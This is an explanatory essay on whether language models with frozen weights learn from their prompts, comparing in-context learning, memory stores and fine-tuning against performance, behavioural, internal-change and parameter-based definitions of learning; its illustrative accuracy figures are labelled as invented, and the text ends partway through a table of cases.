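# Does learning require a change in parameters? Definitions of learning and language models with frozen weights

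## How a language model with fixed weights adapts to its prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. How it continues a given text depends on its parameters, also called weights, a very large set of numbers that its developers set by training and usually leave unchanged once the model is in use. A model whose weights no longer change is called frozen. Frozen models can still adapt to their prompts. For example, if a user defines a newly invented word, the model can use it sensibly for the rest of the conversation.

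Whether a frozen model's adaptation to its prompt counts as learning depends on the definition, and researchers use different ones. On some definitions, a system learns if it does better at a task because of experience, and the frozen model seems to qualify. Others require a lasting change in the system, and some of these require the change to be in the parameters, which excludes the frozen model. The choice of definition matters because some arguments about the safety of deployed models rely on the premise that a frozen model does not learn, which may be true only on some definitions.

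### Parameters, training and freezing

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

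Training uses text in which the next token is already known. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true one. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text in a stage called pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages that also change the weights. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and preference alignment makes responses that people preferred more likely.

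Developers freeze a model's weights just by ending training. The weights are then a file of fixed numbers that the computers running the model read but never change.

### What one pass through the model computes

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar processing blocks. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each block turns those numbers into new ones. The intermediate numbers are called activations and, unlike the weights, depend on the input text.

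Inside each block, the model multiplies each token's activations by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention step compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the stronger the match, the more of the earlier token's value it mixes in. Attention is the only step that passes information between token positions, so a definition early in a prompt can affect a word near the end only through attention.

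A pass through the stack ends in a set of probabilities. Software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities or by some variant of that rule, and adds it to the text. The longer text is the input to the next pass. In the textbook example, after "all" is added to the sentence, the next pass gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The model's output thus becomes part of its context, which is the text available to it when it produces an output. The context also includes the user's messages, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents or notes added by the surrounding software.

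Recomputing every key and value at every step would be wasteful, so the software saves them in what engineers call the key-value cache. *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on serving models efficiently, puts a pass with a cache in one line:

(y, ΔC) = F_θ(x, C_past)

Here x is the new input, C_past is the cache so far, y is the next token and ΔC is what the pass adds to the cache. The parameters θ determine the function F, and nothing in the loop changes them. The cache starts out empty on a new prompt. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. It then generates one token at a time in the decode phase, reading and extending the cache at each step.

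The cache can get large. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) gives its size as 2NLD numbers for a model with N blocks, a context of L tokens and D numbers per token. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had 96 blocks, a maximum context of 2,048 tokens and 12,288 numbers per token. A full context would put about 4.8 billion numbers in its cache, compared with the model's 175 billion parameters. These cached numbers are state, meaning stored material that affects later outputs but that nobody calls a parameter.

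The cache lets the model reuse keys and values that it has already computed, as *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025) explains. If someone deletes the cache and runs the same text through the same weights, the model computes the same keys and values again, apart from rounding. The text of a conversation and the weights are therefore enough to restore whatever a frozen model has picked up during that conversation.

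### An invented word

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on made-up words. People wrote six definitions and an example sentence for the first word, "whatpu", a small furry animal native to Tanzania. GPT-3 had to write the sentences for the other five. Given that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, it wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". For "screeg", to swing a sword at something, it produced a past tense, "screeghed", although the phrase "screeghed at each other" is a bit awkward. The experimenters did this in one sitting, without retries or omissions.

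As GPT-3 processed the definition of "farduddle", it stored keys and values in the cache, and attention could draw on them when the model generated the example sentence. The weights stayed exactly the same. If someone opened a new conversation the next day and asked for a sentence with "farduddle" without giving the definition, the model would be in the same state as before the test.

A frozen model's adaptation to what is in its context is usually called in-context learning, though the name does not settle whether it is learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt, and 71.2% with the most examples they gave it.

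A developer could also get "farduddle" into the model by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. The developer collects sentences that use the word, runs gradient descent on them, and saves the new weights. If this works, the model can use the word in every conversation, for every user, without a definition in the prompt. Fine-tuning usually takes far more data than prompting. According to Brown and colleagues, it takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for a task, while a GPT-3 prompt typically had room for 10 to 100. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats prompting as implicit adaptation and fine-tuning as explicit adaptation. It also describes Text-to-LoRA, which has elements of both because it takes a description of a task in ordinary language and generates weights for it.

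A memory store is a different mechanism, and it affects the model's performance only through the context. Suppose the software around the model keeps a file of notes and, during the first conversation, saves the line "farduddle: to jump up and down really fast". When the user mentions farduddles a week later, the software finds the note and puts it in the context, and the model uses the word correctly. To the user, the system seems to have remembered the word, but as in the original test, a frozen network has processed a prompt containing a definition.

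### Where the term came from, and how far it stretches

Brown and colleagues gave "in-context learning" its current sense in an account of two loops. The outer loop is training, which updates the weights over a huge variety of text. That text often contains small repeated tasks within a single document, and a model that gets better at predicting it develops a general ability to pick up a pattern and continue it. In the inner loop, the model uses that ability on one particular sequence, through its activations and without changing the weights. They called the whole arrangement "meta-learning" and the inner loop "in-context learning". *When Context Sticks* (2026) restates the account six years later with little change.

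"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" introduced the term "in-context learning" partly to avoid confusion. People had been calling the method "zero-shot transfer" because it involved no weight updates, even when the prompt contained several worked examples. In a footnote, the authors explain that their terms are meant "to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training, which later work calls task learning and task recognition. They suspected that the answer varies from task to task, and thought tasks with invented words were among the more likely to be learned from scratch. They were also careful with the word "learning" when they plotted accuracy against the number of examples in the prompt, putting it in quotation marks in "learning curves" and stressing that no gradient updates were involved.

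Later authors have been less cautious, and they disagree about what the term covers. Jurafsky and Martin define in-context learning as learning that improves performance or reduces some loss without gradient-based updates to the parameters. By that definition, an instruction without examples should count if it helps. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also holds that learning can occur while a model is in use, but it excludes prompts that contain an instruction and no examples, which it says do not involve a traditional "learning" process.

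The widest usage comes from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They start from tasks in which a system makes a series of predictions or decisions from a series of observations o₁, o₂ and so on. Such a task is non-trivial if the best possible policy with access to the earlier observations beats the best possible policy that has only the current observation and the time step t:

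E[L(π*(o₁, …, o_t))] < E[L(π*(o_t, t))]

L is the loss, so lower is better, and E is the average over the sequences. The inequality in the paper points the other way, which must be a slip given the surrounding text. They propose that any set of sequences with this property can give rise to some kind of in-context learning.

This definition is broad, and labelled examples are only one narrow case. It also covers instructions, role prompts (such as one that presents a translation as the work of a "masterful French translator"), explanations attached to answers, practice problems without solutions, and the early part of a time series that the model then extends. It includes in-context reinforcement learning, where a network uses the results of its earlier actions to choose better ones with no change to its weights. The simplest cases include working out what a pronoun refers to and matching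 a verb to its subject.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a term this broad is close to empty. They reply with a case much like "farduddle", in which a model is given a truly new definition and uses it to answer later questions correctly. They hope most readers will agree that this model has learned something, and they think it is a small step from there to say the same of a model that keeps track of new characters in a story. The first case is persuasive, but it relies on the reader's judgement, and somebody who thinks learning requires a change in the weights will not share that judgement. The step to the story seems larger than they suggest, because few people would say that they learned something every time they understood a pronoun.

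### What counts as the learner

Some of this disagreement is about the system boundary, which is the choice of what counts as part of the system. We have to make that choice before we can say whether the system changed or got better. For a deployed language model, the three main candidates are the weights alone, the weights together with the context, and the whole product including its memory store. Here is how each applies to "farduddle".

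| Event | Weights alone | Weights plus context | Product plus memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone puts the definition in the prompt | No change | Changes until the context is cleared | Changes until the context is cleared |
| The product saves a note of the definition | No change | Changes whenever the note is loaded | Changes until the note is deleted |
| A developer fine-tunes the model on the word | Changes | Changes | Changes |

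One argument for the narrowest boundary, which includes only the weights, is that F_θ is the same function throughout the conversation and only its input changes. A calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 3 and then 7 for 3 + 4 has not learned anything in between. But the weights can't perform a task without an input, and for most purposes people use and worry about the combination. The calculator argument would also imply that no model has ever learned anything, because training can likewise be described as a fixed procedure that takes in a body of text and a question and puts out an answer.

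Lampinen and colleagues regard the usual distinction between present context and past data as somewhat arbitrary, and partly a product of how engineers currently build and train models. One could instead view the system as adapting continually to a single stream of data. They caution, however, that in present models, learning in context and learning in the weights use different mechanisms, and that transformers generalise differently from what they learn in each way.

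This leaves open which definition of learning, with which boundary, fits what GPT-3 did with "farduddle", and which one people assume when they base a safety argument on a model not learning. Someone who tests a model before release and expects the results to hold afterwards may be relying only on the weights staying the same, which freezing guarantees. Or they may be assuming that the deployed product won't pick up anything in use that would change the results, and freezing the weights does not guarantee that.

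## Definitions that require better performance after experience

On a performance definition, a system learns if it gets better at a task because of experience. The best-known one comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). In his wording, as given on Imperial College London's course page *Definitions of Machine Learning*, a program learns from experience E when "its performance at tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with experience E", where T is a class of tasks and P is a measure of how well the program does them.

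Whoever applies this definition has to choose the experience E, the tasks T and the performance measure P, and the same program can count as learning under one choice and not under another. The definition doesn't require the program to change in any particular way or the improvement to last, and E can reach the program by any route. Suppose the users of an address database correct mistakes as they find them. If T is answering queries about addresses, P is the share of correct answers, and E is the corrections, then the database gets better at T because of E. It therefore learns under this definition, though few people would ordinarily say so.

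### Simon's extra clause, and a line Samuel did not write

The definition that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1983) gave in *Why Should Machines Learn?* also mentions the learner. Doyle (1988), in *On Rationality and Learning*, quotes Simon as defining learning as "changes in the system that are adaptive", meaning that they let the system do the same task, or others from the same population, more efficiently and effectively the next time.

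A language model with frozen weights can meet this definition only if "the system" includes something else that changes, such as the key-value cache. "The next time" requires only that the change last until the next attempt, which it does within a single conversation.

Later authors have classified Simon's definition in opposite ways. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, calls it functional because it identifies learning by what learning achieves. *Learning In Autonomous Robots* instead says that for Simon, learning depends on an internal change in representation. Both readings have some basis, since Simon's sentence has clauses about both change and performance. But the sentence Doyle quotes doesn't contain the word "representation", and it requires only that something in the system change, which is a much weaker requirement than a change in parameters.

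Textbooks and courses often add a third definition, on which machine learning is the field that gives computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". Imperial College London lists it as a common definition and names no author. Others credit Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who wrote a program that learned to play checkers, but the line does not appear in his *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The attribution dates back to at least 1994, when Koza's *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection* attributed a version of the line, phrased as a question, to Samuel "in the 1950s". The line may have started as a paraphrase of Samuel's statement that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually remove much of the need for detailed programming. It can't settle whether a frozen model learns,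 because it uses the word "learn" without defining it.

Samuel's program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards to choose a move. The score was a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage and mobility. The coefficients in that sum are the part of the program most like a language model's weights.

For what he called rote learning, Samuel fixed the features and coefficients in advance. The program saved positions from its games on magnetic tape, along with their scores. In his simplified account, each saved score reflects a search three moves deep, so if the program reaches that position again at the end of a new three-move search, the search is in effect six moves deep. With about 53,000 positions on the tape, the program played a very good opening and recognised most winning and losing endings many moves in advance, but its middle game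 had not improved much. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. His other procedure, learning by generalization, adjusted the coefficients and swapped features in and out, and the resulting program played a good middle game but had weak openings.

Samuel called both procedures learning, although he thought saving positions was perhaps the most elementary kind worth discussing. So the paper that introduced the term "machine learning" already described a learner whose coefficients stayed fixed while its memory grew.

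### Error, confidence and regret

Learning theory has two standard ways of making "does better" precise. One is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An algorithm receives examples drawn at random, each with a correct label, and returns a rule h for labelling new ones. In the basic version the labels come from an unknown rule in a known class H. The class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number of examples that guarantees

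Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

whichever rule in H is the true one and however the examples are distributed. Here error(h) is the chance that h mislabels a fresh example from the same source. The error term ε covers "approximately correct" and the confidence term δ covers "probably", because an unlucky sample can always mislead. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm must have at least a 99% chance of finding a rule that is wrong no more than 5% of the time.

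The other is regret, from the theory of online learning, which doesn't assume random sampling. In each round t the learner sees an input x_t, makes a prediction ŷ_t, and then finds out the right answer y_t. Its regret after N rounds is

R_N = Σ ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t) − min_{h in H} Σ ℓ(h(x_t), y_t)

where ℓ is the loss on one prediction and both sums run over the N rounds. The second sum is the loss of the best single rule in H, chosen with hindsight. A learner succeeds if its average regret, R_N/N, shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on (or falls below it).

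Neither condition involves parameters. In PAC learning, h is a function from inputs to labels, and in online learning, ŷ_t is just an answer. The learner could store information from earlier examples in weights, on a tape or in a prompt.

Neither condition requires the learner to improve, only to reach a set standard. If H contains only one rule, an algorithm that always returns that rule satisfies the PAC condition without looking at any examples, and its regret is zero from the start. By Mitchell's definition, it would not have learned anything.

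### PAC learning with frozen weights

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) adapts the PAC condition to a language model. Pretraining on n examples first produces a model f_θ. θ then stays constant, and the model receives a prompt p, which strings together k inputs from a task with their correct answers, followed by a new input x. Its prediction is the answer to which f_θ assigns the highest probability given p and x.

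Let L be the chance that this prediction is wrong on a fresh input from the task. A family of tasks is in-context learnable if there are thresholds for n and k, depending only on ε and δ, above which every task in the family satisfies

Pr[L − Bayes error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible predictor. This rate is above zero when the same input can have different right answers. The probability is over the pretraining examples and the examples in the prompt. Because the model is frozen, the same f_θ must work for every task in the family. Wies and colleagues call the family efficiently learnable if both thresholds grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

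This framework includes the parameters θ but holds them constant while the model adapts. In effect, the pretrained model is part of the learning algorithm, and the prompt is its sample.

Wies and colleagues then prove that a model pretrained on a mixture of tasks can learn those tasks efficiently from prompts, under assumptions that include a minimum probability for every task in the mixture. In their proof, the examples in the prompt show which pretraining task they come from. They conclude that the prompt mainly helps the model identify the task, and does less to teach it. This is consistent with their proof that the tasks are learnable, because a PAC learner always picks a rule from a class fixed in advance. The PAC condition therefore can't distinguish acquiring a new rule from recognising an old one.

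### A worked example with an invented code

Consider a code that was nowhere in a model's training data. The first letter of a three-letter word moves one place forward in the alphabet, the second moves two places and the third moves three, so CAB becomes DCE. A tester asks a frozen model to encode 200 words, none of which appear among the examples in the prompt. **All the numbers here are invented.**

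| What the context contains | Words encoded correctly (invented) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 1% |
| 4 examples | 35% |
| 16 examples | 90% |
| The same 16 examples with their answers shuffled | 2% |
| No examples, after the tester clears the context | 1% |

In Mitchell's definition, E is here the sixteen examples, T is the encoding of new words and P is the percentage correct. If the learner is the weights together with the context, its score rose from 1% to 90% because of E, so it learned the code. It lost the code when the tester cleared the context.

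If the learner is the weights alone, its performance did not improve, because the weights give 1% accuracy without examples and 90% with sixteen both before and after the test.

The whole product might do better than either. If its software saved the sixteen examples in a memory store and added them to the next conversation, accuracy would return to 90%, and the product would have learned the code and kept it.

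These verdicts differ because the choice of system boundary also determines what counts as the experience E and the task T. Someone who counts only the weights as the system will treat the sixteen examples as part of the question, so that T is "encode this word, given these examples", while someone who includes the context will treat the examples as experience. Mitchell's definition allows both readings.

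Regret gives a similar result. In another invented example, a model encodes a stream of 100 words and is given the right answer after each one. It makes nine mistakes in the first 20 rounds and one in the remaining 80. The true code makes no mistakes, so regret is the number of errors, and average regret falls from 0.45 after 20 rounds to 0.10 after 100. If the software instead clears the context every 20 rounds, the model makes nine mistakes in each block, and its average regret at the end of every block is 0.45, however long the stream. The model therefore meets the standard for learning only in the first deployment, although its weights and the kind of requests are the same in both.

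### Definitions that drop the demand for improvement

Psychologists also debate how to define learning, and some of them don't require improvement. *What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) defines learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment.

A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment. De Houwer and colleagues include this requirement to rule out cases where an animal reacts without learning, such as jumping at a loud bang. Two stimuli occurring together once are enough. An experimenter can test the causal link by varying the regularity and keeping everything else the same. In their example, a dog starts to salivate at a light after food has regularly followed it. The food alone might have caused the change, so the experimenter needs a comparison in which light and food occur just as often but not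 together.

The definition fits the invented code well if it is applied to a model instead of an organism. The regularity is the pairing of words with their encoded forms, and the shuffled prompt corresponds to the unpaired light and food. The shuffled prompt contains the same words and answers, but accuracy is 2% instead of 90%, so the pairing must have made the difference. Whether the definition is met still depends on what counts as the system. The behaviour of the weights alone has not changed, because they respond to any given complete prompt as they always did.

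De Houwer and colleagues define behaviour as every observable response, including electrical activity in the brain, but not the organism's physical makeup. If a model's activations are like brain activity and its weights are like physical makeup, then a change in the weights is not itself learning. Fine-tuning that changed the weights without changing any response would not count as learning, which is nearly the opposite of a parameter definition.

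### Learning something false or harmful

De Houwer and colleagues state that the change in behaviour need not be an improvement. This matters when the experience is misleading. If a user gives the model sixteen examples of a wrong code and it applies that code to new words, it has learned by their definition. By Mitchell's definition, it has learned if P measures agreement with the user's examples, but not if P measures agreement with the real code.

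Scott gave the example of Samuel's checkers program, which got worse at beating strong opponents after learning in games against weak ones. It also got better at beating weak opponents, so by Simon's definition it learned with respect to one task but not another from the same population. Samuel reported that bad play by an opponent often fooled the program, and he changed how it adjusted its coefficients to reduce this effect.

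Even a real improvement may be unwelcome to the agent. Doyle's example is Penelope in the *Odyssey*, who slowed down her weaving because finishing it would have forced her to accept that her husband was dead. Her performance fell if measured by the amount of cloth she produced, but it was excellent if measured by how long she held off her suitors.

A performance definition can handle all of these cases if someone picks the right P, but this dependence on P is a weakness for anyone monitoring a deployed model. A tester whose P is helpfulness could correctly report that a model had learned nothing from its users, even though it had picked up a harmful habit from them. A behaviour definition avoids this problem because it would count the habit as learning.

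### Learning that does not show yet

Neither kind of definition easily covers learning that makes no difference to behaviour at the time. Scott argues that his readers learn something when he tells them he was born on a Tuesday, although it is hard to think of a task they will now do better. He also describes a visitor who happens to notice where a town's library is. The knowledge seems useless until a stranger asks for directions, so one can't always tell when learning something whether that knowledge will improve anything.

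De Houwer and colleagues accept that an experience can change behaviour much later. They cite latent learning, in which rats that have explored a maze without food find food there faster once it is added. Many psychologists take this effect as a reason to define learning by an internal change. In De Houwer and colleagues' view, the exploration caused the later change in behaviour, so the delay is no objection to defining learning by behaviour. But they add that one can claim learning has occurred only after behaviour has changed at least once.

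Requiring an observed improvement seems to date learning too late for some purposes. Suppose a product saves a note about the code in March and nobody mentions the code until June. Nobody can observe a change in its behaviour before then, although it would already do better if someone asked. One solution is to define learning by what the system *would* do if tested. This is fairly practical for a frozen model, because a tester can copy the weights, the context and the memory store and test the copy, but the tester still has to think of asking about the code.

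### Being handed the answer, or more time

Performance can also improve in ways that hardly seem like learning. Scott's example is changing a razor blade, which lets him shave better but is not learning. Simon's definition appears to count this as learning if the razor is part of the system. Mitchell's probably doesn't, because a new blade is not experience, but he leaves "experience" undefined.

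A prompt that contains the answer is a harder case. If it includes the line "CAB becomes DCE" and the tester then asks for CAB, the model only has to copy. Whether this counts as learning on Mitchell's definition depends on how broad the task class T is. If T is that one word, the example takes performance from almost certain failure to success, but if T is all three-letter words, it barely helps. The PAC condition also limits the value of copying, because it measures error on fresh examples, and few of these will repeat earlier ones when there are many possible inputs. Such cases should not be excluded entirely, though, because addresses and birthdays follow no rule that a learner could work out, and being told is the normal way to learn them.

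Extra computing time can raise performance without any new information. Samuel's program played badly if it could look only a few moves ahead, and a deeper search would have improved its play without teaching it anything. But with his rote learning, experience also allowed a deeper search, because saved positions reduced the computation needed and the program could use the time to look further ahead. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* distinguishes systems that only become more efficient from systems that learn at the "knowledge level", meaning that a description of what they know changes over time.

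Doyle holds that memorising a conclusion one could easily derive again is usually not learning, but that it can be when deriving it again would take too much work. In his example, someone who knows how a message was coded and knows enough number theory already has, in principle, everything needed to read it. Finding the key is still learning, because working out the message without it would take too long.

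The same question arises for language models, because a longer prompt means more computation. In the invented example, extra computation alone is unlikely to explain why the sixteen examples help. The shuffled prompt is about as long as the original and takes about as much computation, yet accuracy stays at 2%.

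## Definitions that require a lasting internal change

Psychologists who define learning as an internal change often appeal to latent learning. The classic experiment is Tolman and Honzik's *Introduction and removal of reward, and maze performance in rats* (1930). Hungry rats ran a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots all three groups over 22 days.

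The first group made fewer errors each day, while the second went on making many. The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12 (Macmillan's *Latent Learning*), and from then on these rats did as well as the rats that had found food every day (Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*). By day 12 they had found food only once, which could hardly have taught them the whole route, and extra days of wandering had done little for the second group. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout and had no reason to use it until there was food. The unrewarded rats had improved a little before day 11, but their behaviour showed only a small part of what they had learned.

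### From behaviour to mechanism

De Houwer and colleagues explain why this result led many psychologists to look for a cause inside the animal. Someone who explains behaviour by mechanisms expects the cause of a change to be present just before the change happens. The unrewarded exploration was over by day 12, so something must have preserved its effect, most obviously a lasting change in the rat. It is then easy to conclude that this change is the learning and that the better performance is only a sign of it.

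The other reason is that many things besides learning change behaviour. A person who sprains an ankle walks more slowly, and a tired or unmotivated animal may stop responding. If learning is one of several internal causes of behaviour, psychologists can, at least in principle, distinguish it from injury and fatigue.

*Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) quotes two influential definitions of this type. Lachman (1997) defines learning as the process that develops "a relatively stable modification in stimulus-response relations" through sensory interaction with the environment. He distinguishes this process from its product, the change in behaviour. Michael Domjan's textbook *The Principles of Learning and Behavior* (2010) defines learning as "an enduring change in the mechanisms of behavior". The change must involve specific stimuli or responses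 and result from earlier experience with those or similar ones.

Neither definition specifies where the change must occur. Domjan's "mechanisms of behavior" could include the strength of connections between neurons, but also anything else in the animal that produces behaviour. Both definitions require the change to last, but neither gives a minimum time.

De Houwer and colleagues point out that if an animal can learn without changing its behaviour, and can change its behaviour without learning, then behaviour is a poor guide to whether it has learned. Researchers would need to detect the internal change directly, but it is not clear what changes in an animal or how anyone could tell. In practice, they go back to observing behaviour, which the definition was supposed to replace.

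This is less of a problem for language models, because anyone with access to a model's weights can compare two copies of the file number by number, and can also inspect the cache and read the saved notes. Working out what a change means is much harder. Testers can't tell from a list of the weights that differ whether the model has picked up a new word or a bad habit, and they still find out mostly by watching what the model does.

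De Houwer and colleagues also object to building a particular mechanism into a definition, because researchers should find out by experiment which mechanisms are involved. The same objection applies to defining learning as a change in parameters, since that definition rules out learning with frozen weights before anyone has run a test. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer adds that different systems probably store information in different ways, so definitions based on storage make those systems very difficult to compare.

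### Two attempts at a common definition

Barron and colleagues collected more than 50 definitions of learning from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning. They sorted the definitions into three groups, which treat learning as the processing of information or experience, as a change in behaviour, or as a change in the mechanisms behind behaviour.

Six of the definitions come from machine learning. Four are in the first group, two, including Mitchell's, are in the second, and none are in the third. None of the six mentions parameters. They mention things like acquiring knowledge from examples or performing better in the future. All six date from 1997 to 2005, so they are weak evidence of how the field uses the word now, but they show that computer science has not always defined learning as a change in parameters.

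Barron and colleagues think that most of the definitions fit a common concept, "a structured updating of system properties based on processing of new information". They stress that a change in behaviour can be evidence of learning in this sense but is not the learning itself. They say that machines and reflex arcs can both learn, so a brain isn't required. The definition doesn't require the update to last or to happen in any particular part of the system. A frozen model that reads a new definition in its prompt therefore seems to qualify, provided its cache is part of the system.

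Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning: One definition to rule them all?*, build on this proposal. They start from the problem raised by latent learning, which they call "behavioral silence". They accept that learning is an internal process but want a definition that researchers can connect to something observable, so they require a change in what the system could do, whether or not it ever does it. On their definition, a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties in a way that alters both its "behavioral potential" and how it reacts to that information.

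Each part of this definition is there to deal with a particular problem:

- **Information from the environment.** Injury, ageing and growing up can all change what an organism is able to do. Lövdén and colleagues want to exclude them without attaching a list of exceptions, so they require the change to come from information that the system has taken in from outside. They avoid the word "experience" because it suggests awareness, and few people would accept that computers experience anything.
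- **Behavioural potential.** A rat that has explored a maze could find food faster if there were any, so it has already learned something.
- **Reactions to the same information.** A person who has learned that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently on hearing it a second time. Barron and colleagues had instead required the information to be new, but a system can keep learning from the same material.

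A frozen model can meet all three conditions within one conversation. It processes the definition of "farduddle", can then use the word, and will react differently if the user repeats the definition, for example with a reply that mentions the repetition. The definition of learning doesn't specify a duration, but the change has to last until the system encounters the information again.

This verdict also depends on what counts as the system. Lövdén and colleagues describe a system as a group of interacting elements that form a unified whole, and they allow one system to contain others. A model together with its context and memory store fits that description fairly well. The weights alone may fit it too, but their properties do not change.

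Lövdén and colleagues warn that a purely structural definition, such as one that equates learning with changes in a neural network's connection weights, risks being too narrow for use across disciplines. This doesn't show that the narrow definition is wrong for engineers who only discuss neural networks. The drawback of a broad definition is that it leaves each discipline to define "information" and "behaviour", so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a particular chatbot learns.

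### The parameter definition

The clearest definition of learning in terms of parameters comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines machine learning as the "process of optimizing model parameters through computational techniques", such that the model's behaviour "reflects the data or experience", as quoted in *AI & the Web* (2024), a report from the web standards body W3C.

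On this definition, nothing a frozen model does with its prompt is machine learning, because no process is optimising its parameters. The definition would probably also exclude Samuel's rote learning, which is odd, since the term "machine learning" comes from his paper.

The standard separately defines "continuous learning", "continual learning" and "lifelong learning" as synonyms for "incremental training of an AI system" while the system is in operation. If training means optimising parameters, as the definition of machine learning suggests, then a frozen model does not learn continuously, however much its memory store grows. But the entry refers to training a *system* and doesn't mention parameters. Someone who counted the memory store as part of the system could argue that adding notes to it is a kind of training, though this stretches the usual meaning of the word.

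ISO/IEC's 2025 draft amendment on generative AI describes retrieval-augmented generation, a practice close to a memory store. Software looks up relevant text in files or a database and puts it in the model's context. The draft says that this can augment a language model with new data without needing to fine-tune or retrain it. It doesn't call the result learning, but places its description under the heading "Machine learning concepts", even though the technique doesn't meet the standard's definition of machine learning.

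Popular explanations also use the parameter definition, but often mix it with others. IBM's *What is model training?* describes a model as the result of optimising an algorithm's parameters to improve its performance, first on a training dataset and then on similar new data. ISO's *Machine learning (ML)* says that a learning algorithm keeps updating parameter values as learning progresses. It later describes machine learning as what lets computers use experience to improve their performance on specific tasks, which is close to Mitchell's definition. Mixing the two descriptions does little harm for a model in training, because both usually fit the same events. Once the weights are frozen, however, a model may fit the description based on experience but not the one based on parameters.

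The standard defines *machine learning*, not learning in general. Read strictly, it implies that a frozen model is not undergoing machine learning, but a further argument is needed to show that the model isn't learning. "Machine learning" could name one engineering method, as "machine washing" names one way to get clothes clean.

The parameter definition also depends on what counts as a parameter. According to Loterre's terminology database entry *parameter*, the standard defines a parameter as an "internal variable of a model that affects how it computes its outputs". This definition was presumably meant to cover weights, but it does not clearly exclude the keys and values in a model's cache, which are also internal numbers that affect how the model computes its outputs.

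### Three separate demands

People who say that learning requires "a lasting change in the model" may be combining three demands:

1. Something inside the system changes.
2. The change is in the parameters.
3. The change lasts.

The weakest requirement is that something internal changes, and even definitions based on behaviour may imply it. Lövdén and colleagues suggest that most people who define learning by behaviour would agree that a change in behaviour always has some internal counterpart. If a model with frozen weights answers the same question differently after reading a document, and chance is not the explanation, the difference must be in the context or the state computed from it.

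The second requirement is about where the change must be, and it is the only one that excludes every frozen model regardless of how the system boundary is drawn. The third is about how long the change must last, which is independent of where it is. For example, a developer can undo a change to the weights within minutes, while a note in a file can last for years.

Researchers disagree about the third demand more than the textbook phrase "relatively permanent" suggests. Among the definitions that Barron and colleagues collected, Langley and Simon (1981) require a process that improves later performance "more or less irreversibly". Two years later, Simon's own definition required only better performance the next time. The behavioural ecologists Papaj and Prokopy (1986) defined learning as a *reversible* change in behaviour with experience. In 1989 they stopped trying to define learning and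 instead listed criteria for recognising it, including that the change fades if the experience does not continue, or after a new experience or trauma.

One reason to require a lasting change is to exclude fatigue and other temporary conditions, but it is better to test for those conditions directly. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) discusses habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. Most researchers recognise a short-term and a long-term form, and neither counts as learning until the experimenter has ruled out muscle fatigue (or its equivalent) and dulled senses.

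An experimenter can rule out fatigue without waiting to see how long a change in behavior lasts. The sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica* closes its leaflets when something touches them. In one experiment, drops of water fell on a plant until it stopped closing its leaflets in response. When the experimenter then touched a leaflet with a finger, it closed. The leaflet could still move, so fatigue could not explain why it had stopped responding to water.

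The shuffled prompt in the invented-code example similarly helps rule out other causes, and its result is just as informative if the tester clears the context a minute later. So if a definition requires a lasting change in order to rule out other causes, a test of a frozen model can do that without one. Someone may still care about duration for other reasons, for instance because a lasting change can affect more people.

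### Seven cases

The first table shows how the three demands apply to seven cases. Here, the system is the whole product, including the context and the memory store. If the system were only the weights, nothing inside it would change in the first two cases.

| Case | Does something inside change? | Is it in the parameters? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model uses a word defined in its context | Yes, the context and cache | No | Until the context is cleared |
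| The product saves the definition in a file | Yes, the memory store | No | Until someone deletes the note |
| A developer fine-tunes the model on the word | Yes | Yes | Until the weights change again |
| An engineer edits chosen weights by hand | Yes | Yes | Until the weights change again |
| A storage fault scrambles some weights | Yes | Yes | Until someone restores the file |
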